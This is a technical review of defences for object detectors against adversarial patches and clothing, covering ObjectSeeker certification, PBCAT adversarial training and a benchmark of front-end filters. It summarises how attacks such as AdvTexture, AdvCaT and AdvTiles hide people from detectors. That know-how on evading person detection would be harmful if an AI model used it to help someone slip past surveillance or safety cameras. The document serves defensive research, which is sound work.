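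Suppose the image is 620 by 620 pixels, with horizontal and vertical lines every 20 pixels. A person fills a box 200 pixels wide and 400 high, from 100 to 500 pixels below the top edge. The person holds a patch of 62 by 62 pixels, 1% of the image, from 230 to 292 pixels below the top edge. Masking everything above the horizontal line at 300 removes the patch and leaves the lower half of the person visible. Masking everything below the line at 220 also removes the patch and leaves the head and shoulders. The detector only has to recognise the person in one of these copies, or in a copy masked on one side of a vertical line.

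The detector's output on a copy of the image without adversarial pixels does not depend on what the attacker prints on the patch, so the certification procedure can compute that output in advance from the clean image.

The masked copies also produce many duplicate and partial boxes, which ObjectSeeker removes in two steps:

- **Filtering:** it drops a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
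- **Merging:** it groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap and replaces each group with one box covering all of them.

The output consists of the boxes from the original image and the merged boxes. On a clean image, the detector usually finds the object in the original, and filtering removes the duplicates. Under a hiding attack, the original has no box for the object, so filtering keeps the boxes from the masked copies.

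### What ObjectSeeker certifies

An attacker who knows the procedure could make the detector report false boxes on the original image so that filtering drops the good ones. The proof covers this case. Let b_m be a good box from a copy without the patch and b_gt the true box. If filtering drops b_m, a box of the same class must cover more than a share τ of it (here, τ is the filtering threshold of 0.6). That box must then also cover more than the following share of the object:

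$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

The bars denote area, and b_m∖b_gt is the part of the good box outside the true box. If the detector draws a box exactly around the visible lower half of the person in the example, b_m has an area of 40,000 pixels and b_gt has an area of 80,000. The bound is 0.6 × 40,000 / 80,000 = 0.3, so some "person" box always covers at least 30% of the person. Merging can only enlarge the boxes, so it doesn't lower this share. The procedure certifies an object if the bound exceeds a chosen threshold T for every allowed patch position.

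The main results use T = 0, which requires a box of the correct class to cover only some part of the object, so a box around the entire image would be enough. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that DetectorGuard could meet the same requirement by replacing its alarm with one full-image box for every class. Those boxes would signal that something may be wrong but would not locate the object.

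The stricter version certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With the YOLOR detector, it certified 48.3% of objects on Pascal VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

The next table compares the two defences under the weaker requirement, with YOLOR and one square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" means the gap between the patch and the object's box is more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "on" means the patch overlaps the box. Only ObjectSeeker's figures also guarantee the class.

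| | Clean AP50 | Certified recall, far | Close | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, undefended | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, undefended | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

For 58.9% of the objects in Pascal VOC, no single square patch covering 1% of the image and placed far from the object can hide it, however the attacker designs the patch. Enlarging the patch to 10% of the image barely changed the results for far and close patches.

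The last column matters most for patches that people wear or hold, and its guarantee covers fewer than one object in five. Some of this can't be fixed, because 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, which can hide them completely. But requiring the box to cover more of the object also greatly reduces certified recall. Averaged over different values of T, certified recall on Pascal VOC was 34.5% for far patches and 4.35% for patches on the object.

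### Limits of the guarantee

ObjectSeeker's certificate assumes one patch. If two patches lie on opposite sides of a line, both masked copies made from that line still contain adversarial pixels. Xiang and colleagues extended the method by combining masks in pairs, which greatly increases the number of detector runs. For two patches of 0.5% each, they report certified recall of 51.7% for far patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. They checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions in 200 images, so these figures are estimates, not proofs.

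Zheng and colleagues describe certified defences as limited by a predefined size and number of patches. ObjectSeeker uses the patch size only to calculate the certificate. The deployed defence runs the same way for any patch, but nobody can certify it against a patch of unlimited size.

The guarantee covers only hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker may make appearing attacks easier, because it keeps the boxes from the original image and adds boxes from the masked copies. A patch that the detector classifies as a person in any of these images could put a false person in the output.

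The number of detector runs is another obstacle. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second on Pascal VOC, but they used eight GPUs, smaller images and only 10 lines in each direction. DetectorGuard needs only about twice the computation of an undefended detector.

### The benchmark's comparison with front-ends

Zheng and colleagues normally put a patch on every labelled person, according to their supplement. This breaks the one-patch assumption, so they ran a separate test with a limited number of patches per image. The patches came from T-SEA and were optimised against the detector alone. The table gives person AP50 for some of the defences.

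| | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 67.35 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 84.74 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 |

Against these patches, PAD and NutNet protected the detector much better than ObjectSeeker. DetectorGuard's AP50 is hard to interpret because DetectorGuard returns no boxes when it raises an alarm, and the score depends on how the evaluation treats that case.

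AP50 describes the result of one attack, penalises false boxes and requires accurate positions. Certified recall covers every attack within the limits, but it ignores false boxes and, at T = 0, accepts almost any overlap. The difference in required overlap may explain part of ObjectSeeker's lower AP50, since a box merged from partial detections can satisfy the certificate with an IoU below 0.5.

The test also favoured the front-ends, because the attacker did not try to evade them. A patch designed to evade NutNet could lower its score of 87.42, but no patch within the limits can reduce ObjectSeeker's certified recall. On this reasoning, a narrow guarantee is worth more than a high score that nobody has tested against an adaptive attack.

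The argument is strong for a single patch on a wall or at the roadside, where ObjectSeeker certifies a large share of objects, but weak for a patch on a person's chest, where more than 80% of objects have no certificate. Protection for those objects depends on ObjectSeeker's measured performance, as it would with a front-end.

An object without a certificate may still be hard to hide. It loses its certificate if the proof fails for a single patch position, and the proof allows pixel values that a printer may be unable to reproduce. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) measured the gap between certified and actual protection by attacking certified defences for image classifiers. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet than on a simpler dataset of traffic signs, and it shrank as the patches became smaller. So the amount by which certificates understate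 protection may vary widely between settings.

### Certified defences since ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker still appears to be the most recent certified patch defence for object detectors. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark includes only two certified defences, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard. Newer certified methods mostly protect classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4% over PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defence by Xiang, Mittal and a co-author. Jacob and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to classifiers that list every kind of object in an image without locating them. On COCO, their method had an average precision of 85.3 on clean images and a certified average precision of 44.9. The undefended model scored 91.1 on clean images.

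Other certificates for detectors cover small changes spread over the whole image, and they are hard to scale. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a method that needed 2,000 detector runs for one certified prediction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a detector based on YOLOv2, but with a much smaller network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

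## Training the detector itself on attacked images

Front-ends and certified defences mask parts of the image. Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead.

The main argument for this approach is that an attacker has no separate filter to fool. An adversarially trained detector also doesn't have to decide what counts as a patch. This matters for adversarial clothing, because a filter that located the pattern perfectly would blank out most of the person. The trained detector keeps its original structure, so it runs as fast as before.

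An adversarially trained detector is also easier to test, because it has gradients all the way from output to input. *PBCAT* therefore needed no gradient approximation to attack its own detector. With a front-end such as SAC, a tester has to approximate some of the gradients, and a poor approximation can make the defence look stronger than it is.

Full gradients don't guarantee a thorough test, though. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested three earlier training methods. The original tests had used attack steps as large as the entire allowed change. One method, AARD, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 under attack, but when the steps were a quarter as large, its AP50 was 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of an ordinary detector.

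The measured error rate also depends on the number of attack steps. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained an image classifier on images with patches at random positions. Its error rate was 16.8% after 50 attack steps but 57.2% after 1,000.

### The training objective

Training against patches means solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta}\ \mathcal L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p\odot M),\,y\big)\Big]$$

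where f is the detector with weights θ, L_d is its loss, x is a training image and y its true boxes and labels. The perturbation δ_p changes the image only where the mask M is 1, and β limits the change to any one pixel. The inner search for an attack and the outer update of the weights alternate as in SAC's self adversarial training, but here the weights are the detector's.

If M is 1 everywhere and β is very small, the formula describes training against faint noise over the whole image, which researchers have studied far more than patch training. In patch training, M is 1 only in a small area and β can be much larger.

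The inner step makes this expensive, because the training program has to repeat it as the weights change.

### From one patch to many objects

Rao and colleagues worked with small images that each show one object. They gave each image one patch and kept it away from the centre so that it would not cover the object. At every attack step, the most thorough version of their method tried moving the patch up, down, left and right, which took four extra passes through the network, and chose the move that raised the loss most. Half the images in each training batch were clean. On CIFAR10, a set of everyday objects, the error rate on clean images fell from 9.7% to 8.8%. On traffic signs it stayed at 2.7%.

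A street scene may contain many people, each with a patch that needs its own position. *PBCAT* estimates that Rao and colleagues' method would then need n × k × (1 + t) passes per training step, for n objects, k attack steps and t candidate positions. With ten people, ten attack steps and four candidate positions, that is 500 passes. A single pass can compute the gradients for all ten patches, but testing the candidate positions one patch at a time would still take 400 passes.

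Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, addressed a different cost. A universal patch has to work on many images, so making a new one for every weight update takes far too long. They kept a collection of patches and improved it during training. At each step, the program picks a stored patch Ξ, attacks the current network for a few steps to get a stronger patch ξ, and trains the network on ξ. It then moves the stored patch part of the way towards the stronger one:

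$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi,\qquad\sigma=0.25$$

The next attack that updates that patch has a good starting point, so it needs only a few steps. A varied collection of patches also prevents the network from adapting to a single pattern.

Metzen and colleagues also used this method to train a YOLOv3 detector to find traffic lights, although *PBCAT* describes it as a method for classifiers. Each image had one patch, which covered 0.45% of the image and never touched a traffic light. Patches reduced an ordinary detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09. The detector trained this way scored 0.35 under attack, or 0.38 when the stored patches started as pieces of real photographs. The training did not lower its score on clean images.

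The ordinary detector's recall fell only from 0.47 to 0.37, so false traffic lights must account for much of its lost mAP. The trained detector therefore resisted appearing attacks as well as hiding attacks. These scores use a lenient IoU threshold of 0.1. The experiment shows that patch training can work for a detector against one small patch placed away from the objects. It does not show whether patch training works in the harder case where several people each wear a patch.

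### AdvOD trains against faint noise

PBCAT builds on the training recipe of Li and colleagues, which *PBCAT* calls AdvOD. AdvOD trains the detector on COCO without patches, against noise that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

A detector consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and further layers that turn these features into boxes and classes. Developers usually take a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then train the whole detector on a smaller detection dataset. Earlier work used adversarial training only in this second stage. Li and colleagues started with a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, and changed its weights at a tenth of the normal rate to preserve what it had learned.

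On Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN trained with the recipe reached an AP50 of 32.2 under a noise attack, compared with 19.0 for ordinary adversarial training. Its score on clean images was also higher, at 69.7 compared with 58.5. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the backbone was trained at the full learning rate. Training for ten times as long with an ordinary backbone did not make up the difference.

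AdvOD saves time with FreeAT, which updates the detector and the attack together, using weight and pixel gradients from the same backward pass. It repeats this several times on each batch and goes through the dataset proportionally fewer times, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. Training with a full ten-step attack needs about eleven passes for each weight update, but raised AP50 under attack only from 32.2 to 32.4.

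The cost in clean accuracy remained high. Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on COCO was 62.2 after ordinary training and 49.3 with AdvOD.

### Clothing that works from several sides

A patch on someone's chest stops working when the person turns around. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments instead. Their attack, AdvTexture, optimises a tile that repeats without visible joins. The optimisation uses random crops that wrap around the tile's edges, so that any piece of the fabric should work. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the fabric.

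AdvTexture is easy for people to notice. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvCaT, which is designed to look like ordinary camouflage. The attack adjusts the control points that determine the shapes of the coloured areas. It renders the result on a 3D model of a person from different angles and distorts the surface to imitate moving cloth.

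The patches used in training usually cover only a small part of a person. Patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT) is meant to make a detector robust to adversarial clothing as well as patches, without using any such clothing in training.

### How PBCAT makes its training images

PBCAT trains on COCO, and each labelled object has a 50% chance of getting a patch. The other objects get no patch, so that the detector stays good at finding objects without one. Each patch is a square with sides about 28% as long as the diagonal of the object's bounding box. For a person in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch is about 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box.

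PBCAT draws each patch's position at random from a normal distribution around the centre of the box. If every patch sat in the middle of its box, the detector could use the patch to locate the box and score well in training without learning to recognise the person. Random placement removes only part of this clue, because the detector can still infer the length of the box's diagonal from the patch's size.

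PBCAT divides the patch into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each about 8 pixels wide in this example. It computes the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to each pixel and keeps the 32 squares with the largest average gradient. The mask M is 1 on those squares and 0 elsewhere. One backward pass gives the gradients for every patch in the image, so PBCAT doesn't have to try different positions.

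**Noise over the whole image.** PBCAT then adds the faint noise from AdvOD, δ_g, so that the full perturbation is

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\,x)+\delta_g,\qquad\|\delta_g\|_\infty\le 4/255$$

where Apply puts the selected squares in their places in the image. The noise covers everything, including areas that no training patch reaches, but is too weak to hide the objects.

PBCAT reuses gradients as AdvOD does, so each backward pass updates both the detector's weights and the attack. It uses each batch eight times and moves the patch's pixels by 8/255 each time, so eight moves in the same direction reach the limit β of 64/255. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours with AdvOD. *PBCAT* attributes the extra time mainly to selecting the squares, which its code does on the CPU.

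PBCAT lets a training patch change each pixel by at most 64/255, a quarter of its range, so the object partly shows through. These patches are therefore weaker than the printed ones the detector has to withstand.

### Which parts of PBCAT matter

*PBCAT* tests how much each part of its method contributes, using a Faster R-CNN detector. The attacker has full access to the trained detector. The table gives person AP50 under the patch attack of Thys and colleagues (AdvPatch) and the two clothing attacks.

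| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected squares and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | about 60 | 56.4 |

The paper prints both 60.2 and 63.3 for PBCAT against AdvTexture.

Training on patches alone did not help even against patches. This is surprising, because Rao and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues had succeeded with patch training. Their success may be due to stronger training patches, since both groups ran several attack steps before each weight update and limited the pixel changes less tightly.

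Noise made the largest difference against AdvPatch. The ablation doesn't include a version with noise and without patches, so the nearest comparison is AdvOD, although some of its training settings differ. AdvOD scored 56.1 against AdvPatch, 30.5 against AdvTexture and 39.6 against AdvCaT. Adding ordinary square patches to the noise therefore seems to have raised the score against AdvPatch but lowered it against the two clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Only the version with selected squares beat AdvOD on all three attacks.

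Further tests changed how PBCAT builds the patch, with noise included each time:

| Change to the training patch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squares, chosen at random | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| 30% of the squares, by gradient | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| 70% of the squares, by gradient | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
| Single pixels instead of squares | 67.4 | 20.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 by 4 squares | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
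| 4 by 4 squares, patch 1.5 times as wide | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 4 by 4 squares, patch twice as wide | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

The first row is the best evidence for using gradients to choose the squares. It used the same amount of patch as PBCAT but chose the squares at random, and it scored more than 40 points lower against AdvTexture.

Doubling the patch width in training halved the score against AdvTexture, an attack that uses clothing, and also lowered the score against AdvPatch. In the earlier example, the wider patch would measure about 126 pixels, more than the width of the person's box. PBCAT suggests that such patches may destroy too much information about the object and exceed what the network can learn. Faint noise can cover the whole person without this problem.

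The results are very sensitive to these settings, and the developers seem to have compared settings on the same three attacks used for the main results, so different settings might work better against a new attack. PBCAT did well against two other kinds of patch, scoring 90.9 against T-SEA and 86.3 against a naturalistic patch, but neither attack was adaptive.

### Limits and newer attacks

*PBCAT* reports that its training method slightly lowers clean accuracy and leaves open whether this is unavoidable. Person AP50 on clean INRIA photographs fell from 96.2 to 95.4. The loss may be larger for other objects, since AdvOD lost almost 13 points over all COCO classes, but *PBCAT* gives no clean score for those classes. The paper also notes that more robust person detectors could make surveillance more intrusive.

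Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT on YOLO detectors, which much of the work on front-ends uses. PBCAT needs an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available for the specialised networks in current YOLO models. They estimate that training one takes three or four times as long as ordinary ImageNet training, so PBCAT is quick only if a suitable backbone already exists. The closest work on YOLO is Bayer and colleagues' retraining of YOLOv10 in rounds.

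The evidence from real clothing is also limited. A detector trained with PBCAT detected the wearers in most frames of four videos, but the creators of AdvTexture and AdvCaT supplied the videos, so nobody had designed the clothes to fool that detector. PBCAT's developers argue that digital tests are enough because printing errors and changes in lighting weaken an attack.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that argument. Against one clothing pattern, Jedi had a higher digital AP50 than AdvOD, 17.24 to 11.08. But when two people wore the printed clothes, the detector missed them in 87.5% of frames with Jedi and 64.84% with AdvOD. Digital scores therefore may not even predict which defence will do better in practice.

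Their attack also shows how much an adversarially trained detector can lose when the attacker targets it. Like AdvCaT, it optimises clothing on a 3D model, but the pattern does not have to look like camouflage, so every part of the texture can change freely. The results for Faster R-CNN trained with AdvOD were:

| Clothing pattern | Digital person AP50 | Frames in which the printed clothes hid the wearer |
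|---|---|---|
| Optimised against an ordinary detector | 62.65 | 5.47% |
| Optimised against AdvOD | 5.97 | 76.56% |

AdvOD had scored 30.5 against AdvTexture and 39.6 against AdvCaT in *PBCAT*'s adaptive tests, so this attack is considerably stronger. Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT, but its score of about 60 against AdvTexture could also fall sharply under an attack with this much freedom.

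Natural-looking clothing attacks have improved too. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles and optimises both the pattern on each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. In digital tests on an ordinary YOLOv5, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT. The gap was much larger at some viewing angles, such as 45 degrees, where AdvTiles succeeded 97.3% of the time and AdvCaT only 19.6%. AdvCaT is one of the two clothing attacks used for PBCAT's main results, but Wang and colleagues did not test AdvTiles on any adversarially trained detector.

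## Do front-ends catch patches they were not built for?

New attacks such as AdvTiles are a problem for front-ends too. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard learn from example patches, and an attacker can always use a pattern that wasn't among them. PAD and NutNet don't need example patches, so they should in principle cope better with new attacks.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how much detection can suffer when the patch is new. They pasted ten patches into photographs from ImageNet and COCO and trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contained a patch. When training and test images had the same patch, the best classifier was right about 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best classifier averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, and it was not the one that had done best on familiar patches. Averages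 on COCO ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. Training on a single patch is an extreme case, and these classifiers do not locate the patch, so the experiment shows that new patches can be harder to detect but does not measure how well any front-end handles them.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests this on a much larger scale, with 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They ran eight of the attacks against every detector, which gave 88 patches, and added six from the other five attacks. They digitally pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 photographs from the INRIA and COCO test sets. These 94,000 images form the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset.

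The main ranking covers nine front-ends under hiding attacks. Each patch is designed to defeat the detector under test but not the defence, which makes the test hard for the detector but easy for the front-end. Several of the defences did much worse under the benchmark's adaptive attacks.

The eight main attacks include several variants of the same methods. According to the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, three are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two are versions of AdvTexture, applied here as patches. The others are AdvPatch and two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, which make their patches with image generators. GNAP uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), and DM-NAP uses a diffusion model. The benchmark uses a picture of a dog for both.

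Zheng and colleagues also changed some of the defences to make the comparison fairer. They blanked out the patches that Ad-YOLO detects, which the original leaves in the image, and replaced the partial darkening in LGS with full blanking. They had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete, which may have lowered its score.

### Three defences are almost level

The table shows AP50 for the person class, with the mean across all detectors and the lowest score on any one of them. The undefended detectors averaged 92.70 on clean images.

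| Defence | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

Every front-end helped on average, and the top three were within 0.6 points of each other. NAPGuard was best on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. The front-ends differed more in their worst cases. NutNet's lowest score was almost nine points above that of any other front-end. Most of the lowest scores came from Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector that scored only 4.56 without a defence. But on YOLOv7, the detector that the attacks damaged least, NutNet lowered the mean from 65.14 to 63.66.

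NutNet and PAD did well without training on any patches, which supports looking for general properties. But this approach doesn't guarantee good results. Jedi detects patches by their high entropy, which new patches should also have, and it scored slightly below SAC.

NAPGuard's score is harder to interpret because many of these patches were not new to it. Wu and colleagues report in their supplement that its training set consisted of T-SEA patches and two GAN-made dog patches. Its training photographs also came from the INRIA and COCO test sets, so they probably included some of the benchmark's scenes. On YOLOv2, person AP50 with NAPGuard was 72.87 against T-SEA but 47.48 against one version of AdvTexture.

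The benchmark includes lower scores than those in the table. AdvCloak, a rectangular patch designed for clothing, reduced person AP50 to 4.17 with SAC, and AdvTshirt reduced it to 8.19 with Ad-YOLO. Both figures are well below the minimum listed for each defence, so the main ranking evidently leaves these patches out.

### Naturalistic patches

The next table compares AdvPatch with the two naturalistic attacks. "Overlap" measures how well the front-end located the patches. It is the number of correctly flagged pixels as a percentage of all pixels that were flagged or part of a patch, counted over all images.

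| | AdvPatch: AP50 | Overlap | GNAP: AP50 | Overlap | DM-NAP: AP50 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.89 | – | 73.48 | – | 71.23 | – |
| SAC | 52.37 | 20.92 | 73.47 | 0.07 | 71.42 | 1.32 |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.34 | 17.85 | 75.48 | 4.61 | 72.16 | 1.84 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 65.18 | 81.26 | 10.59 | 74.01 | 35.01 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 21.35 | 83.15 | 25.45 | 84.59 | 18.60 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 8.34 | 67.51 | 13.80 | 72.08 | 7.74 |
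| NutNet | 72.32 | 20.80 | 80.50 | 38.86 | 81.32 | 13.04 |

Against the GAN-made patches, SAC changed nothing and Ad-YOLO gained 2 points. One reason is that there was much less to gain, since the undefended detector already scored 73.48. With SAC or Ad-YOLO in place, people with a naturalistic patch were still easier to detect than people with AdvPatch. (The undefended scores in this table are too high to fit the overall mean of 30.74, so they probably cover a different selection of detectors.)

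Even if the GAN-made patches did little harm, the overlap scores show that SAC missed almost all of them. PAD and NutNet found more of them and gained between 7 and 13 points, so finding the patches could still improve results.

SAC had similar results in other tests. On Wu and colleagues' dataset, SAC and PatchZero both had a patch AP50 of zero on three groups of naturalistic patches. Both also scored zero on AdvCloak, even though it doesn't look natural. Lin and colleagues put a GAN-made patch on each person and found that SAC lowered AP50 from 63.7 to 57.5 on YOLOv2 and from 87.7 to 72.3 on YOLOv4, but raised it from 47.1 to 58.2 on YOLOv3.

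Zhang and colleagues report better results for ASD, their wavelet-based defence, when it is placed in front of an adversarially trained detector. The combination scored at least 89.62 against five GAN-made patches. However, they give no score for the detector alone, so we can't tell how much ASD contributed.

### High frequencies or unfamiliar patterns?

Researchers disagree about why front-ends miss naturalistic patches. Wu and colleagues attribute this to high frequencies, and NAPGuard's training is based on that idea. As evidence, they compared the frequency content of clean images, images with AdvPatch patches and images with GNAP patches. The three groups differed most at high frequencies, where the GNAP images were closer to the clean images than the AdvPatch images were.

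Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five attacks and found little difference between the high frequencies of naturalistic and other patches. They argue instead that defences fail on patches that differ from those they know. To measure the difference, they use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a standard network computes from them:

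$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero.

The results for patches optimised against Faster R-CNN fit this explanation well. The distances between the three noisy patches (AdvPatch, T-SEA and AdvTexture) ranged from 57 to 75, while their distances from the two naturalistic patches ranged from 149 to 173. The naturalistic patches were also further from the clean samples than the noisy ones were, so they do not seem to escape detection by resembling ordinary photographs. The gap was much smaller for Deformable DETR, with distances of 61 to 97 among the noisy patches and 107 to 137 between noisy and naturalistic ones.

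The best evidence in the benchmark is an exception, the AdvTexture patch on YOLOv2. It was unusually far from the other noisy patches, at 142 to 163, and it reduced NAPGuard's score to 47.48. The patch doesn't look natural, so its unfamiliar pattern is a more likely reason for the failure. Wu and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. Before they added any frequency-based training, their patch detector had an AP50 of 42.07 on AdvTshirt, which was noisy but new, and 68.00 on GNAP patches, some of which it had seen in training.

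Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence against the frequency explanation. AdvPatch and AdvTexture had stronger contrasts than clean image crops at five successive scales, from very fine to coarse, so noisy patches stand out at lower frequencies too. But the comparison included no naturalistic patches, so it can't explain why those go undetected.

On balance, unfamiliarity is the better explanation, but the FID evidence is limited. It covers only one patch per attack for each detector, and both naturalistic patches show dogs, so the distances may reflect those particular pictures. Both explanations could also be partly true, since a patch with unusual fine detail is one kind of unfamiliar patch.

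A defence's success on one set of naturalistic patches may not carry over to another set from the same attack. In Wu and colleagues' tests, NAPGuard detected DM-NAP patches with an AP50 of 98.66, although it had not been trained on any. The benchmark used DM-NAP patches made to attack other detectors. On these, NAPGuard's masks had an overlap score of only 35.01, and person AP50 rose by less than 3 points.

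### Retraining on more varied patches

If defences miss patches because they are unfamiliar, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on APDE, using 60% of the images for training. They left AdvCloak and AdvTshirt out of training to test the defences on unseen attacks. Their supplement also compares APDE with the smaller GAP dataset, whose training set contains seven patches.

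| Person AP50 | Original | Retrained on GAP | Retrained on APDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, AdvCloak | 4.17 | 63.19 | 71.29 |
| SAC, AdvTshirt | 34.27 | 45.06 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO, AdvCloak | 18.29 | 21.04 | 22.36 |
| Ad-YOLO, AdvTshirt | 8.19 | 29.83 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard, AdvCloak | 52.21 | (original training set) | 73.16 |
| NAPGuard, AdvTshirt | 50.21 | (original training set) | 70.89 |

SAC's low rank is therefore due more to its training data than to its segmenter. GAP's seven patches were enough for most of its improvement on AdvCloak, but improvement on AdvTshirt required the wider variety of patches in APDE. More data can also hurt, as retraining on APRICOT photographs lowered NAPGuard's scores on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt to 43.85 and 41.27.

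Ad-YOLO gained much less on AdvCloak. Lack of variety can't be the whole reason, because it improved by only 6 to 8 points even on attacks in its new training set. It may be limited by having to learn ordinary objects as well as patches, as Wu and colleagues suggested when their single-class detector found patches better.

Across all three defences and seven attacks, retraining raised AP50 by an average of 15.09 points. SAC's gain on AdvCloak made up about a fifth of the total, and without it the average would be 12.5. Scores on naturalistic patches also rose. NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP went from 71.37 to 85.71, but this time the training set included DM-NAP patches. The result therefore shows that a front-end can learn to find naturalistic patches of a kind it was trained on, but it doesn't show that a front-end will find new kinds.

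AdvCloak and AdvTshirt were also only partly new to APDE, because they targeted YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and APDE's training set contained patches from eight other attacks on the same detectors. An attacker with a new method and a new detector might do better.

### Shape and size

To test the effect of patch shape, Zheng and colleagues used a square T-SEA patch, the rectangular AdvCloak, a circular sticker, a dog-shaped patch and a patch with a cartoon pattern. They conclude that NAPGuard is weaker against irregular shapes because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches.

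Their results give this little support. NAPGuard's AP50 was 78.54 for the square and between 74.09 and 77.36 for the circle, dog and cartoon, but only 52.21 for the rectangle. The rectangular patch, AdvCloak, was the hardest for all nine front-ends, including NutNet, which scored 64.14 on it and at least 81.94 on the others. Each shape came from a different attack, so the test can't separate the effects of outline and pattern.

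Larger patches are easier to find, but the defended detector still does worse on them because they hide more of the person. Lin and colleagues tested plain grey squares, which hide part of the person but contain no attack. AP50 on YOLOv2 was 79.8 when the square's side was 20% as long as the diagonal of the person's box, and 33.4 when it was 40%. In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, those squares cover 10% and 40% of the area.

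### Appearing attacks

To test appearing attacks, Zheng and colleagues pasted a patch that imitates a person into photographs without people. AP50 here measures how well the detector finds these false people, so lower is better.

| | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | SSD | Mask R-CNN | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.43 | 23.36 | 12.93 | 2.99 | 1.78 | 10.59 |
| Ad-YOLO | 35.13 | 25.84 | 14.48 | 4.65 | 2.76 | 13.25 |
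| SAC | 18.23 | 24.07 | 10.96 | 7.01 | 1.79 | 6.20 |
| NAPGuard | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
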